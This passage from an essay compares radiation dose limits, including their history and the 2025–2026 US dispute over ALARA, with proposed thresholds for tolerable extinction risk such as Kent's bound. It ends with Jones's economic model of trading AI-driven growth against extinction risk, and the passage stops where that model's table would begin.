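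Regulators fill this gap with the linear no-threshold (LNT) assumption, which extends the straight line from higher doses down to zero. Half the dose then carries half the risk, and every dose carries some risk. ICRP halves the slope for low doses and low dose rates, because the survivors received their doses almost at once, whereas cells have time to repair some of the damage from a slow dose. The size of this correction is a matter of judgement. Without the correction, a year at 20 mSv would carry a risk of about 1 in 600.

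Nuclear workers are a more direct test because they receive small doses over many years. In 2023 Richardson and colleagues published a study in the *BMJ* of about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States. The death rate from solid cancers rose by about 52% per gray of accumulated dose, and the increase per gray was no smaller among workers who had received less than 100 milligrays. If 20% of people would die of solid cancers without this exposure, the added risk of death is very roughly 10% per sievert, or twice ICRP's figure. Studies like this one cannot fully rule out other causes, such as smoking, but they give little support to the idea that doses received slowly are harmless.

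In 1977 ICRP called the straight line a deliberately cautious assumption and warned that the true risk might be lower. It has never claimed that the evidence proves the line right at the lowest doses. Shrader-Frechette and Persson (2001), in *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection*, describe the line as an ethical precaution under uncertainty. But estimating the risk to a worker at the limit does not require extending the line far beyond the data. Someone who receives 20 mSv a year passes 100 mSv after five years, and the main uncertainty is then how much less harmful a dose is when received slowly. Doubts about low doses matter more for the public limit and for how hard employers should try to reduce doses that are already small.

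### The comparison with safe industries

ICRP first based its limits on explicit risk estimates in 1977, in Publication 26. It kept the existing limit of 50 mSv a year for workers and justified it by comparing radiation work with other jobs. Pochin, an emeritus member of the Commission, explained the reasoning in a 1979 talk, *The Importance of Radiation Risk Assessment*.

Where employers enforced the limit and reduced doses as far as was reasonable, workers received about 5 mSv a year on average. ICRP at the time put the risk of fatal cancer at just over 1% per sievert, so a year's dose of 5 mSv would cause about 6 deaths per 100,000 workers. Serious hereditary defects in the workers' families added about 2 per 100,000, and accidents added another 1 or 2. The total was about 1 in 10,000 a year, or 100 per million, which Pochin compared with death rates from accidents in other industries.

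| Occupation | Deaths per million workers per year |
| --- | --- |
| Clothing and footwear, Britain, 1959–70 | 3 |
| Engineering and electrical goods, Britain, 1959–70 | 23 |
| Trade, United States, 1975 | 60 |
| Manufacturing, United States, 1975 | 80 |
| Chemicals, Britain, 1959–70 | 87 |
| Radiation work at 5 mSv a year, including hereditary defects | about 100 |
| Service and government, United States, 1975 | 115 |
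| Shipbuilding, Britain, 1959–70 | 162 |
| Transport and public utilities, United States, 1975 | 330 |
| Mining and quarrying, United States, 1975 | 630 |

Pochin concluded that radiation work was about as dangerous as occupations that people regarded as essentially safe. His American figures support this, since five of the seven groups had a higher death rate than radiation work. But in 11 of the 13 British industries he listed, the rate was below 100 per million, often far below. The figures for other industries covered only accidents, however, and radiation work would have compared better if they had included deaths from dust or chemicals.

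The comparison also used the average radiation worker, but some workers received much more than 5 mSv. At 50 mSv a year, the cancer risk was about 6 in 10,000. Pochin also used a broader index, which included non-fatal harm and the years of life lost to each death. By that measure, a workforce that received 50 mSv every year would suffer as much harm as one with 350 fatal accidents per million workers, about the average for British coal miners. Meeting the "safe industry" standard therefore depended on employers keeping most doses far below the limit.

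A standard based on the risks of other jobs becomes stricter as those jobs become safer. The overall death rate in the American industries fell from 240 per million in 1955 to 150 per million in 1975. HSE's current figure for fatal accidents at work is under 1 in 100,000 a year. To match it, radiation workers could receive an average of only 0.25 mSv a year, assuming a 4% risk of death per sievert.

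### The lower limit of 1990

By 1990 scientists had followed the bomb survivors for longer and revised their estimated doses, and the estimated risk per sievert had risen three- or fourfold. At the new estimate of 4% per sievert, the average worker's dose of 5 mSv carried a cancer risk of 2 in 10,000, so the radiation workers of the 1970s had not met ICRP's standard after all. A worker exposed to the annual limit of 50 mSv for fifty years would have received 2.5 Sv and had a 10% chance of dying from it.

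In Publication 60, ICRP cut the limit to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. It wanted to keep a worker's career dose below about 1 Sv, and expected that workers would rarely come near it. At 4% per sievert, a worker who received 1 Sv would have a 4% chance of dying from a cancer caused by the job.

The new limit was lower in millisieverts, but the estimated risk at the limit was higher. In 1977 ICRP had thought a year at the limit carried a cancer risk of about 6 in 10,000, and in 1990 it accepted about 8 in 10,000. ICRP had changed the role it gave the limit. According to *Dose Limits and Risk*, it now defined the limit as the boundary between unacceptable and "just tolerable" risk, which is a weaker claim than saying the job is safe.

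Britain's HSE had set a similar limit. *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, published in 1988 and revised in 1992, suggested that no large group of workers should ordinarily face a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000. This was roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, such as some kinds of mining. For members of the public exposed to a hazard for the benefit of society, HSE set the limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000. HSE chose both limits by looking at the risks people already ran and judging how much risk was tolerable, rather than deriving them from radiation science. Starr's revealed-preference method also starts from existing risks, but here a regulator made the final decision.

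When the NRC revised its rules in 1991, it kept the US limit at 50 mSv a year instead of adopting the lower one, citing its regulatory experience. At 4% per sievert, a year of exposure at that limit carries a risk of 1 in 500, twice HSE's boundary for workers. The NRC had intended the limit to match the risk of death in industries without radiation.

### Justification, optimisation and limitation

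In ICRP's system, dose limits are the last of three principles:

- Justification: nobody should introduce a practice that exposes people to radiation unless it does more good than harm.
- Optimisation: those responsible should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account.
- Limitation: no individual should receive more than the dose limit.

A dose below the limit is therefore not enough to make a practice acceptable. In the 1950s, many shoe shops X-rayed customers' feet to check the fit of new shoes. Regulators no longer allow this, because customers can try the shoes on. Smoke detectors contain radioactive material, but they save lives and expose people to only a tiny dose.

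Optimisation involves weighing costs against benefits. Suppose a shield would cost $40,000 and reduce a maintenance crew's combined dose by 100 mSv over the shield's lifetime. At a 4% risk of death per sievert, it would prevent 0.004 deaths, at $10 million per death prevented. Whether that is reasonable depends on the value placed on a life, which ICRP's principle does not specify.

In practice, doses are far below the limits. *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public* (Wagner, Kanter and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 only 22% of monitored workers at US Department of Energy sites received any measurable dose, and that those who did averaged 0.5 mSv. At commercial reactors in 2022, 58% of monitored workers had no measurable dose and none received more than 30 mSv. One reason is ALARA. Another is that employers set their own limits below the legal one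 so that nobody exceeds it by accident. Point Lepreau, for example, is allowed to average doses over five years but normally holds its workers to 20 mSv every year.

The table shows the chance of eventually dying of cancer from one year's dose, assuming a risk of 4% per sievert for workers and 5% for the public.

| Dose in a year | Who receives it | Chance of death from that dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
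| 50 mSv | Worker at the US limit | 1 in 500 |
| 20 mSv | Worker at ICRP's limit | 1 in 1,250 |
| 5 mSv | Average radiation worker, 1970s | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 mSv | Member of the public at the limit | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.5 mSv | Average US Department of Energy worker with a measurable dose, 2023 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.001 mSv | Most exposed neighbours of Point Lepreau | 1 in 20 million |

An American worker at the legal dose limit faces 100 times the risk of the average Department of Energy worker with a measurable dose. One could cite either risk as the level society accepts from radiation.

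### Why the public limit is stricter

The usual reason for a lower public limit is that workers get a job in return for their dose, while the plant's neighbours benefit much less. Workers also know about the risk and wear dosimeters, while the public includes children, who are more sensitive to radiation, and people who may live near a site all their lives. The public limit applies to the most exposed people, so the average dose is lower still. At Point Lepreau, even the most exposed neighbours receive about 0.1% of the limit.

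In 1977 ICRP judged that a yearly risk of death between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 would probably be acceptable to any member of the public. It recommended a limit of 5 mSv in any one year and 1 mSv a year for lifelong exposure. Under the risk coefficient used at the time, 1 mSv carried a risk of about 1.2 in 100,000, just above the top of that range. ICRP made 1 mSv its main public limit in 1985 and has kept it since, although the higher coefficient used now puts the risk at 5 in 100,000. That is five times the top of the 1977 range but half HSE's boundary for the public.

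Pochin found the risk to the public harder to put in context than the risk to workers. Natural hazards have known death rates, but nobody imposes them. Emissions from coal-fired power stations are imposed in the same way as radiation, but nobody could yet estimate their risk with confidence. He insisted that comparing numbers could not settle whether a risk was acceptable.

Some ethicists object to the gap between the two limits. Shrader-Frechette and Persson want regulators to be more cautious about allowing workers higher doses than the public, and cite an earlier proposal by Silini to protect both groups equally. The case for a gap is strongest when workers understand the risk and could find other work. If the only employer in town is a uranium mine, a worker's agreement is weak evidence that the risk is fair.

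### The American dispute of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to speed up reactor construction. It directed the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order criticised the linear model as lacking a "sound scientific basis".

Two months later, Wagner and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, a government laboratory for nuclear energy, recommended keeping the 50 mSv limit for workers and dropping every ALARA requirement below it. They suggested considering a 100 mSv limit later and wanted to raise the public limit from 1 to 5 mSv. The Department of Energy's nuclear office, which promotes nuclear power, funded the report.

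Critics of the assumption that cancer risk rises in a straight line with radiation dose offered three main kinds of evidence. Studies generally found no statistically significant harm from doses below 100 mSv delivered slowly. People in parts of Kerala in India and Ramsar in Iran, where natural radiation is far above the regulatory limits, showed no conclusive increase in cancer. Laboratory work also found that cells repair damage from low doses, so the straight line could overestimate the risk.

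The first two findings are weaker than they sound, because a study too small to detect the predicted number of deaths would find nothing significant even if the prediction were right. The report also applies the 100 mSv figure to the dose in a single year. A worker who received 50 mSv a year would pass a total of 100 mSv early in the third year, and within a few more years would reach the range where the survivors' data clearly show a risk. In the 1990s the Health Physics Society, a professional body that the report cites in support, had advised against calculating risks below 50 mSv in a year or 100 mSv in a lifetime. That advice does not cover a career spent at the limit. For the public, the linear model puts the risk from 5 mSv at 1 in 4,000 a year, well above HSE's boundary.

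The NRC rejected the scientific half of the argument. It had already turned down three petitions against the linear model in 2021. The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety* reported that the US National Academy of Sciences and the International Atomic Energy Agency, among others, supported the model at the time. In the rule it proposed in July 2026, the NRC again found no alternative ready for regulators to use. It cited a 2020 review of low-dose studies, which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than about 10 mSv. A threshold that low could not justify a limit of 50 mSv.

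Even so, the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its rules while keeping the limits of 50 mSv and 1 mSv. It argued that a duty to do what is "reasonable" had turned into pressure to make every possible reduction, with no clear stopping point. Many companies spent more to avoid a given dose than the NRC considered worthwhile in its own guidance. Under the proposed "graded approach", employers would have to take specified precautions as doses rose towards the limit. Workers would also be allowed to exceed the annual limit in planned cases if they stayed within a multi-year limit, and companies could apply for higher limits for the public case by case.

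Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compared ALARA to a rule that drivers must not only obey a speed limit but also drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, agrees that people cannot tell what counts as reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that without the rule, companies would lose their incentive to maintain practices that protect workers and the public. Many traffic laws do require drivers to go slower than the limit when conditions make that speed unsafe, so Nieh's comparison supports his case less than it seems to. But the complaint about uncertainty is valid, because a reactor designer has to choose a wall's thickness years before an inspector judges it.

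The NRC could quantify only small savings, about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry. It also expects benefits it could not quantify, especially for new reactor designs. Existing operators could keep their current programmes, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), so doses may not rise much at first. The legal meaning of the limit would change immediately. ICRP set its limit at the edge of what is tolerable because a separate duty would keep most doses far lower. Without that duty, American law would treat a dose just under 50 mSv as good enough, provided the employer had taken the specified precautions.

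The Department of Energy has already stopped using ALARA, according to McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). The public comment period on the NRC's proposal closed on 31 August 2026, and Texas Public Radio reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027. On 3 November 2026, the NRC published another rule under the same executive order, on disputes over reactor licences (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The NRC does not appear to have issued a final radiation rule by early December.

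## Radiation limits as a standard: arguments for and against

A worker who receives the maximum permitted radiation dose for a year has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of eventually dying from it. Allowing the same risk to each person from extinction would permit a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of extinction, or 8 million expected deaths a year. But one worker at the limit accounts for 0.001 expected deaths, and allowing only that many from extinction would permit a yearly risk of about 1 in 8 trillion, which is 8 billion times lower.

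The second figure also depends on how many workers one counts. A thousand workers at the limit account for one expected death a year, which would allow an extinction risk of 1 in 8 billion. The dose limit does not cap the number of people who may work with radiation, so it does not cap total deaths. Anyone converting a radiation rule into an extinction limit must therefore also choose which group of people to count.

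### Kent's one in a quadrillion

Kent started from a limit that protects the public rather than workers, taken from criteria for disposing of solid radioactive waste that Britain's National Radiological Protection Board (NRPB) published in 1992. By his account, the yearly risk of serious harm from a disposal site had to be below 1 in 100,000, and operators had to keep looking for ways to reduce it until it was below 1 in 1 million. A separate limit of 1 in 1 million a year covered unlikely natural events that could expose people to doses high enough to injure them directly.

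These limits apply to the "critical group", the people most at risk because of where or how they live. This group usually numbers between a few and a few hundred. Kent expected an accident of this kind to typically kill fewer than ten people and used five as a round figure. On his reading, British policy does not allow any risk above 1 in 1 million a year of killing about five people.

That is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing by the 6 billion people then alive gives 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year, or roughly 1 in a quadrillion. Kent argued that an acceptable risk of killing everyone should be well below this, based on the same premises about risk aversion he had applied to the collider bounds.

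If he had assumed a larger accident, one that killed 300 people in the critical group instead of five, the same method would have allowed an extinction risk 60 times higher, though the choice of rule affects the result far more.

### A gas that reaches everyone

Also in 1992, Britain's pollution inspectorate drafted an authorisation for waste gases from Sellafield, a site that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Sumner and Gilmour (1995), in *Radiation Protection and Moral Theory*, describe the effect of one of these gases, krypton-85. A year's discharge at the authorised limit would give the average person in the world 27 billionths of a sievert, about 1/100,000 of the dose from natural radiation. But the doses to 4.5 billion people add up to 123 sieverts, and at a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, they would cause about six deaths.

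An extinction risk with six expected deaths a year would have an annual probability of around 1 in a billion. That is about the same as the asteroid test's limit and roughly a million times higher than Kent's. The table compares the rules for a population of 8 billion.

| Radiation rule | Risk to each exposed person | Expected deaths | Yearly extinction risk with the same expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
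| One worker, one year at the dose limit | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 8 trillion |
| 1,000 workers, one year at the dose limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 8 billion |
| British waste criterion, on Kent's reading | 1 in 1 million | 0.000005 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion |
| A year's krypton-85 from Sellafield, at the authorised limit | 1 in 740 million | 6 | 1 in 1.3 billion |

In the last row, the individual risk and the extinction risk are almost the same because krypton already reaches everyone. The small difference comes from growth in the world's population. The two readings differ substantially only when a rule written for a small group is applied to the whole world. Krypton is therefore the closest precedent in the table for an extinction risk, although its victims would die separately and most of humanity would survive.

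The British government defended the discharges by calling the risk to individuals "vanishingly small". Sumner and Gilmour reply that a tiny risk to each person does not make a hazard acceptable. They give the example of a gunman in London who has vowed to kill one person at random. Each Londoner's chance of being the victim is one in several million, yet the police should obviously stop him.

The gunman example gives less support to an extremely strict limit on extinction risk, because the gunman will certainly kill somebody, whereas a 1-in-a-quadrillion risk of extinction will almost certainly kill nobody. Treating the two alike also requires Kent's premises about risk aversion.

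Kent argues that consistency with established radiation policy requires his limit, but the krypton case weakens this claim. If British regulators were willing to authorise discharges expected to cause six deaths a year worldwide, their policy on total deaths was much looser than he suggests. He could reply that the discharges were wrong, as Sumner and Gilmour's criticisms suggest, but he would then be making a moral argument for changing the policy rather than appealing to consistency with it.

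The waste criterion also has a different purpose, which is to protect people living near a site from bearing an unfairly large personal risk for everybody else's benefit. At an extinction risk of 1 in a quadrillion, each person's risk is far below 1 in 1 million. Kent carried over the expected deaths from the rule, but the rule was mainly meant to limit individual risk.

Rules for accidents that kill many people at once are a better precedent than radiation limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that regulators often set separate limits for individual risk and for single events with many victims. Many use the same individual limit of 1 in 1 million a year, but their limits for large accidents vary widely. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in 1 million, for the transport of dangerous substances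 in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland.

These limits would allow an extinction risk between 1 in 8 trillion and 1 in 800 quadrillion a year if expected deaths were held constant. Kent's figure falls within this range, so it is less eccentric than it looks. But the range covers a factor of 100,000, and the conversion assumes that a limit for 1,000 deaths still makes sense for an event that kills 8 million times as many people.

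### Counting future lives

Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ counts only people who are alive now. To include later generations, he supposed that about 10 billion people would be alive at any time, that each would live for 100 years, and that humanity would last for the Earth's remaining billion years. The number of future lives is then

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷.

This is 10 million times the present population, which he rounded to 10 billion. Dividing the earlier limit by 10 million gives 10⁻²² a year, or 1 in 10 billion trillion.

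Kent called this calculation crude. He left out the settlement of other planets, which could greatly increase the number of future lives and so tighten the limit. But expecting humanity to survive for a billion years is optimistic. If natural hazards carry an extinction risk of 1 in 1 million a year, as Ord's estimates suggest, humanity can expect to last only about another million years. The same method then gives a limit of 10⁻¹⁹, a thousand times looser than Kent's, and including risks from human activity would loosen it further.

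Kent found some support in the NRPB's guidelines, under which people living at any time in the future should have at least as much protection as people do today. The International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a similar principle for radioactive waste in 1995, according to Shrader-Frechette and Persson. These rules are good precedents for treating a death in the year 3000 as seriously as one today. But they cover harm to people who will exist, while the calculation requires counting it as a loss if those people are never born. Kent thinks this loss falls both on the people who would never exist and on us, who would have no descendants, but he admits that each view has problems.

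### What the limits have in their favour

Regulators set radiation limits in public, gave reasons for them and revised them as the evidence changed. They had done so before anyone worried about colliders, so physicists could not have adjusted the limits to suit their own experiment. Kent points out that none of the main public discussions of the collider bounds compared them with the rules for any other hazard. Such a comparison would at least have forced the physicists to explain why a looser standard should apply to their experiment than to a waste site.

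Radiation regulators also have long experience with harm that nobody can observe. At low doses, the extra cancers cannot be distinguished from the many that would have occurred anyway, and British officials described the predicted deaths as "notional". Sumner and Gilmour replied that people have the same obligations to victims they cannot identify as to those they can. They thought genetic tests might one day show which cancers radiation had caused, and argued that a moral excuse is weak if better tests would invalidate it.

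An extinction risk of 1 in 1 million a year would be as hard to observe as the cancer risk from low doses of radiation, so radiation protection is a useful precedent for acting without waiting for proof. But the evidence for radiation is much better. Scientists have measured the cancer risk at high doses and extrapolate from it to low doses. They can't estimate extinction risk this way because there are no smaller extinctions to extrapolate from.

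Few people, if any, seem to have proposed the workers' limit as the standard for extinction. The closest arguments use existing safety limits of all kinds as an upper bound on tolerable extinction risk. *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the LessWrong forum, collects limits for bridges, dams, aircraft and reactors. One example is the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper whose 1-in-16 yearly chance of collapse people considered unacceptable. The post concludes that anyone gambling with everybody's life should tolerate much less risk than they would for a collapsing skyscraper.

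The philosopher Huw Price (2023) similarly argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatened the human species.

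The workers' limit can be used as a ceiling without settling the dispute over how to read it. A yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable on both readings, because it is too high for each person and far too high for everyone together. HSE's limit for the public, 1 in 10,000, is a more suitable ceiling because most people exposed to an extinction risk are not doing a job that creates it. This lower ceiling would be enough to reject some versions of the Cold War benchmark. But a risk just below the ceiling would still mean up to 800,000 expected deaths a year, so meeting it is very weak evidence that an activity is acceptable.

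### Consent and pay

Radiation workers know about the danger, earn a wage and can leave, whereas nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction. If the limit for workers is higher than the limit for the public because workers have agreed to the risk, the workers' limit should not apply to people who have not agreed.

Shrader-Frechette and Persson doubt that workers' consent justifies their higher limit. Its defenders often say that dangerous jobs pay more to make up for the risk. This is true of workers as a whole, but studies that divided them into groups found the extra pay only among those who were white, male, unionised, young and college-educated. Most American uranium miners are Native Americans from areas with high unemployment, and many of them would otherwise have no job. Workers' children, who did not consent to the risk, may also inherit genetic damage.

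The workers' limit is too loose a standard for extinction risk, whether or not workers consent to their exposure. Their consent would cover only themselves, and without it the limit may already be too high for them. This objection does not affect Kent's figure, because the neighbours of a waste site have not agreed to the risk.

### Nobody left to compensate

Extinction rules out the remedies available after a radiation accident, when victims can sue, the government can pay for their treatment, and regulators can tighten the rules. Lauriston Taylor, a pioneer of American radiation protection, wanted victims to receive free treatment and compensation because lawsuits wasted so much time and money.

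In practice, compensation has been unreliable. Shrader-Frechette and Persson write that the US government had not compensated most radiation victims, including 500,000 servicemen exposed to fallout from nuclear weapons. Some countries also cap the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. It is therefore doubtful that radiation limits are acceptable only because victims can expect compensation.

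A more important difference is that regulators can correct mistakes in radiation limits. ICRP cut its dose limit for workers in 1990 after the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned out to have a higher cancer risk than scientists had thought. If regulators set the limit on extinction risk too high, they could not discover the error by counting early victims. This is a good reason to add a safety margin, but it does not show how large the margin should be. A factor of ten would have covered ICRP's mistake, since its estimate of the risk per sievert rose only three- or fourfold, but the disputed estimates for catastrophic risks differ by far more than a factor of ten.

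### Limits that nobody can verify

A more practical objection to Kent's limit is that no safety study could show that an experiment meets it. A calculation may put the risk at 1 in a quadrillion, but the argument behind the calculation is much more likely than that to contain a mistake.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments are flawed. A statistical analysis of medical research suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retraction misses many errors, so serious flaws are probably more common. Ord and colleagues also counted about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument for the safety of Brookhaven's collider. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

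Combining independent safety arguments reduces the chance of error, but meeting Kent's limit would take many of them. If each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, it would take five to reduce the chance that all of them fail to 1 in a quadrillion, and eight to meet his limit for future lives. The main study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider offered three successive arguments. If they were fully independent and had the same failure rate, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. The risk of disaster would be lower still, because the Earth might survive even if all three were wrong, but nobody knows how much lower.

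Some physicists have claimed far smaller probabilities. Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the black hole study, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk cited in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a paper on how courts might handle dangerous experiments. The paper raises the same objection to such figures.

Much looser limits than Kent's have the same problem. Ord and colleagues tried a limit of 1,000 expected deaths for the Large Hadron Collider, which allows a total risk of about 1 in 6.5 million and is about 150 million times looser than Kent's. If the safety report had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15% to meet this limit. They thought nobody could assume this without a further argument.

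If people had to prove that every activity met a limit this strict, they could do nothing. Ord and colleagues consider someone dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two remote possibilities cancel out. Price thinks a practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm.

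These replies exempt pencils from the limit, but not an experiment for which somebody has proposed a credible route to disaster. Kent's limit would forbid such an experiment unless its supporters could show that it was safe with a certainty that science rarely, if ever, provides. A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ could still describe how small the true risk ought to be, but regulators could not use it as a test for approval.

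### Whether the standard is utopian

Kent anticipated the objection that his limits were "impossibly Utopian" and would stop many activities besides collider experiments. He answered that a limit of 1 in 1 million was already widely used, and that careful work could probably make the risk from specific mechanisms many times smaller. He accepted that strict limits might delay or prevent some interesting experiments. He thought society would have to reconsider the limits if it became clear that nobody could apply them consistently, but that it was premature to worry about this until someone identified specific examples.

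This is a reasonable answer for colliders, where physicists could have done more theoretical work before the full experiment. It is less convincing elsewhere, because 1 in a quadrillion is a billion times stricter than the limits he cites as a starting point. Influenza research is the kind of example he asked for, because researchers disagree by a factor of ten million about its risk of starting a pandemic. Even if only a tiny fraction of pandemics could cause extinction, researchers who disagree this much cannot show that they meet his limit.

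Kent also considered the objection that people care about more than survival. Many enjoy risky pleasures, and humanity might prefer a fuller life to a slightly safer one. He replied that saving lives is a more widely shared value than most, and that no other basis for policy has comparable support. A simpler reply is that people who choose a risky pleasure such as mountaineering endanger mainly themselves, while those who run a dangerous experiment endanger everyone.

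### Leaving out the benefits

Critics say that Kent counts the cost of a risk and ignores what people gain by taking it. This is a fair criticism of his limit but not of radiation protection in general, because ICRP's first principle is that a practice must do more good than harm. Sumner and Gilmour quote the formula that ICRP gave for this in 1977:

*B* = *V* − (*P* + *X* + *Y*).

Here *V* is the gross benefit, *P* the cost of production, *X* the cost of protection and *Y* the cost of the harm that remains. The net benefit, *B*, presumably has to be above zero.

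Sumner and Gilmour doubt that anyone could apply the formula to a real case. If Sellafield releases its krypton, the operator saves the cost of capturing it, while nearly all the people who die as a result will live abroad and gain nothing. The same problem would arise for an extinction risk that one company or country imposed on the rest of the world.

Kent accepts only part of the criticism. He thinks it does not apply to his argument about the collider bounds, because voters would have refused to let the experiment kill 120 people whatever its scientific benefits. But he concedes that 10⁻¹⁵ a year may be too strict, because the chance that an experiment leads to a life-saving discovery need not be small by comparison.

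Kent's concession should probably go further. An extinction risk at his limit causes 0.000008 expected deaths a year among 8 billion people. By HSE's figures, a laboratory with 1,000 staff can expect up to 0.01 deaths a year from accidents at work, over a thousand times as many. Staff, unlike the public, accept their risk, but nobody would close a useful laboratory to prevent so few expected deaths among the public either. If only people now alive count, Kent's limit is too strict for any activity with a substantial benefit.

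Counting future lives changes this result. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ a year amounts to an expected loss of 100 lives a year, which is too high to justify many experiments. Whether the limit is absurdly strict or too lenient therefore depends mostly on whether to count future lives, which radiation rules do not cover.

### Keeping the duty without the number

The ALARA duty may apply to extinction risk better than any dose limit. Koessler and colleagues report that many industries use some version of it, and that the duty typically ends where the cost of a further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Supporters say it encourages people to keep reducing risk. Critics say it is vague and can stifle innovation and make people too cautious. The NRC made similar criticisms when it proposed to drop the rule.

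The ALARA duty avoids several problems with Kent's number. It allows for costs, and nobody has to prove that the risk is below 1 in a quadrillion. Physicists may not know whether an experiment's risk is 1 in a billion or far lower, but still know that a second independent safety study would make a hidden error less likely to go unnoticed. ALARA also takes account of how many people are at risk. ICRP's wording, quoted by Sumner and Gilmour, covers "the number of people exposed" as well as their individual doses.

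However, ALARA cannot replace a limit. If every way of reducing a risk is very expensive, ALARA alone would allow the activity to continue however dangerous it was. In radiation protection, the dose limit prevents this. For extinction, the limit on risk to individual members of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, could serve as a ceiling, but a risk just below it would still be enormous.

Applying the duty also requires putting a price on the lives saved. A critic quoted by Sumner and Gilmour complained that Sellafield had spent £500 million on a treatment plant to prevent two theoretical deaths a year, or £250 million for each annual death prevented. At that price, it would be worth spending £2 billion to remove an extinction risk of 1 in a billion a year, which causes eight expected deaths a year. Removing a risk of 1 in a quadrillion a year would be worth only £2,000, less than the cost of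 a serious safety study. But if future lives count as Kent suggests, removing this smaller risk would be worth £25 billion.

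## Counting the benefits: economic models and stated tolerances

Unlike the three benchmarks, economic models take into account what people would gain by taking a new risk. Economists estimate how well off people would be with and without an activity, then work out the probability of extinction at which the two options are equally good. Below that probability, a planner who wants the highest expected welfare would go ahead. The main models are about artificial intelligence (AI), which could make people far richer but might also kill everyone.

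### Faster growth for a chance of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, set out a simple model of this choice. Jones, a Stanford economist, later published it in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year. With AI it grows by 10%, but there is a one-off probability δ that everyone dies as soon as people start using the technology. If *U*₀ is total future welfare without AI and *U*₁ is the total if AI goes well, the planner should go ahead when

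(1 − δ) × *U*₁ > *U*₀.

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁. If AI would raise total welfare from 90 to 100, for example, the planner would accept a risk of up to 10%.

The gain in welfare depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists describe with a curvature parameter, γ. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

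The model also needs a value for being alive at all. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. If today's consumption *c* is 1 and death counts as 0, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* with logarithmic utility and 7 − 1/*c* when γ is 2. Both formulas give 6 today. Jones discounts future welfare by 2% a year, half of which allows for ordinary deaths. Adding up all future years gives these totals:

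| Curvature | Welfare without AI | Welfare with AI | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 1 (logarithmic) | 300 + 50 = 350 | 300 + 250 = 550 | 36% |
| γ = 2 | 350 − 25 = 325 | 350 − 8 = 342 | 4.9% |

Jones reports 35% for the logarithmic case because he uses a γ of 1.01. At a γ of 3, the acceptable risk falls to 1.9%.

The drop is so steep because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. At a γ of 2, a year of life is worth 6 now and at most 7, so even instant, unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most 1 in 7. Ordinary growth would provide about half of that gain anyway, which leaves an acceptable risk of about 7%. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for unlimited wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists assume a γ above 1.

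He also considers a version in which the danger continues for as long as people use the AI. If the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction a year and raises annual growth to 10%, the planner should stop using it once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, that point comes after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a total risk of 33%. With a γ of 2, it comes after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and the total risk has been 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner should not start using the AI in either case.

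That last answer applies to someone with average American consumption. At a γ of 2, a person with half as much would accept the 2% yearly risk until their consumption reached about 86% of the American average. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so a rich country that refused the gamble would be refusing it for people who might want to take it. But a poor country that accepted it would impose the risk on everyone else.

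### Longer lives

AI might also lead to cures for cancer and heart disease. Jones assumes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest one-off risk of extinction his planner would accept.

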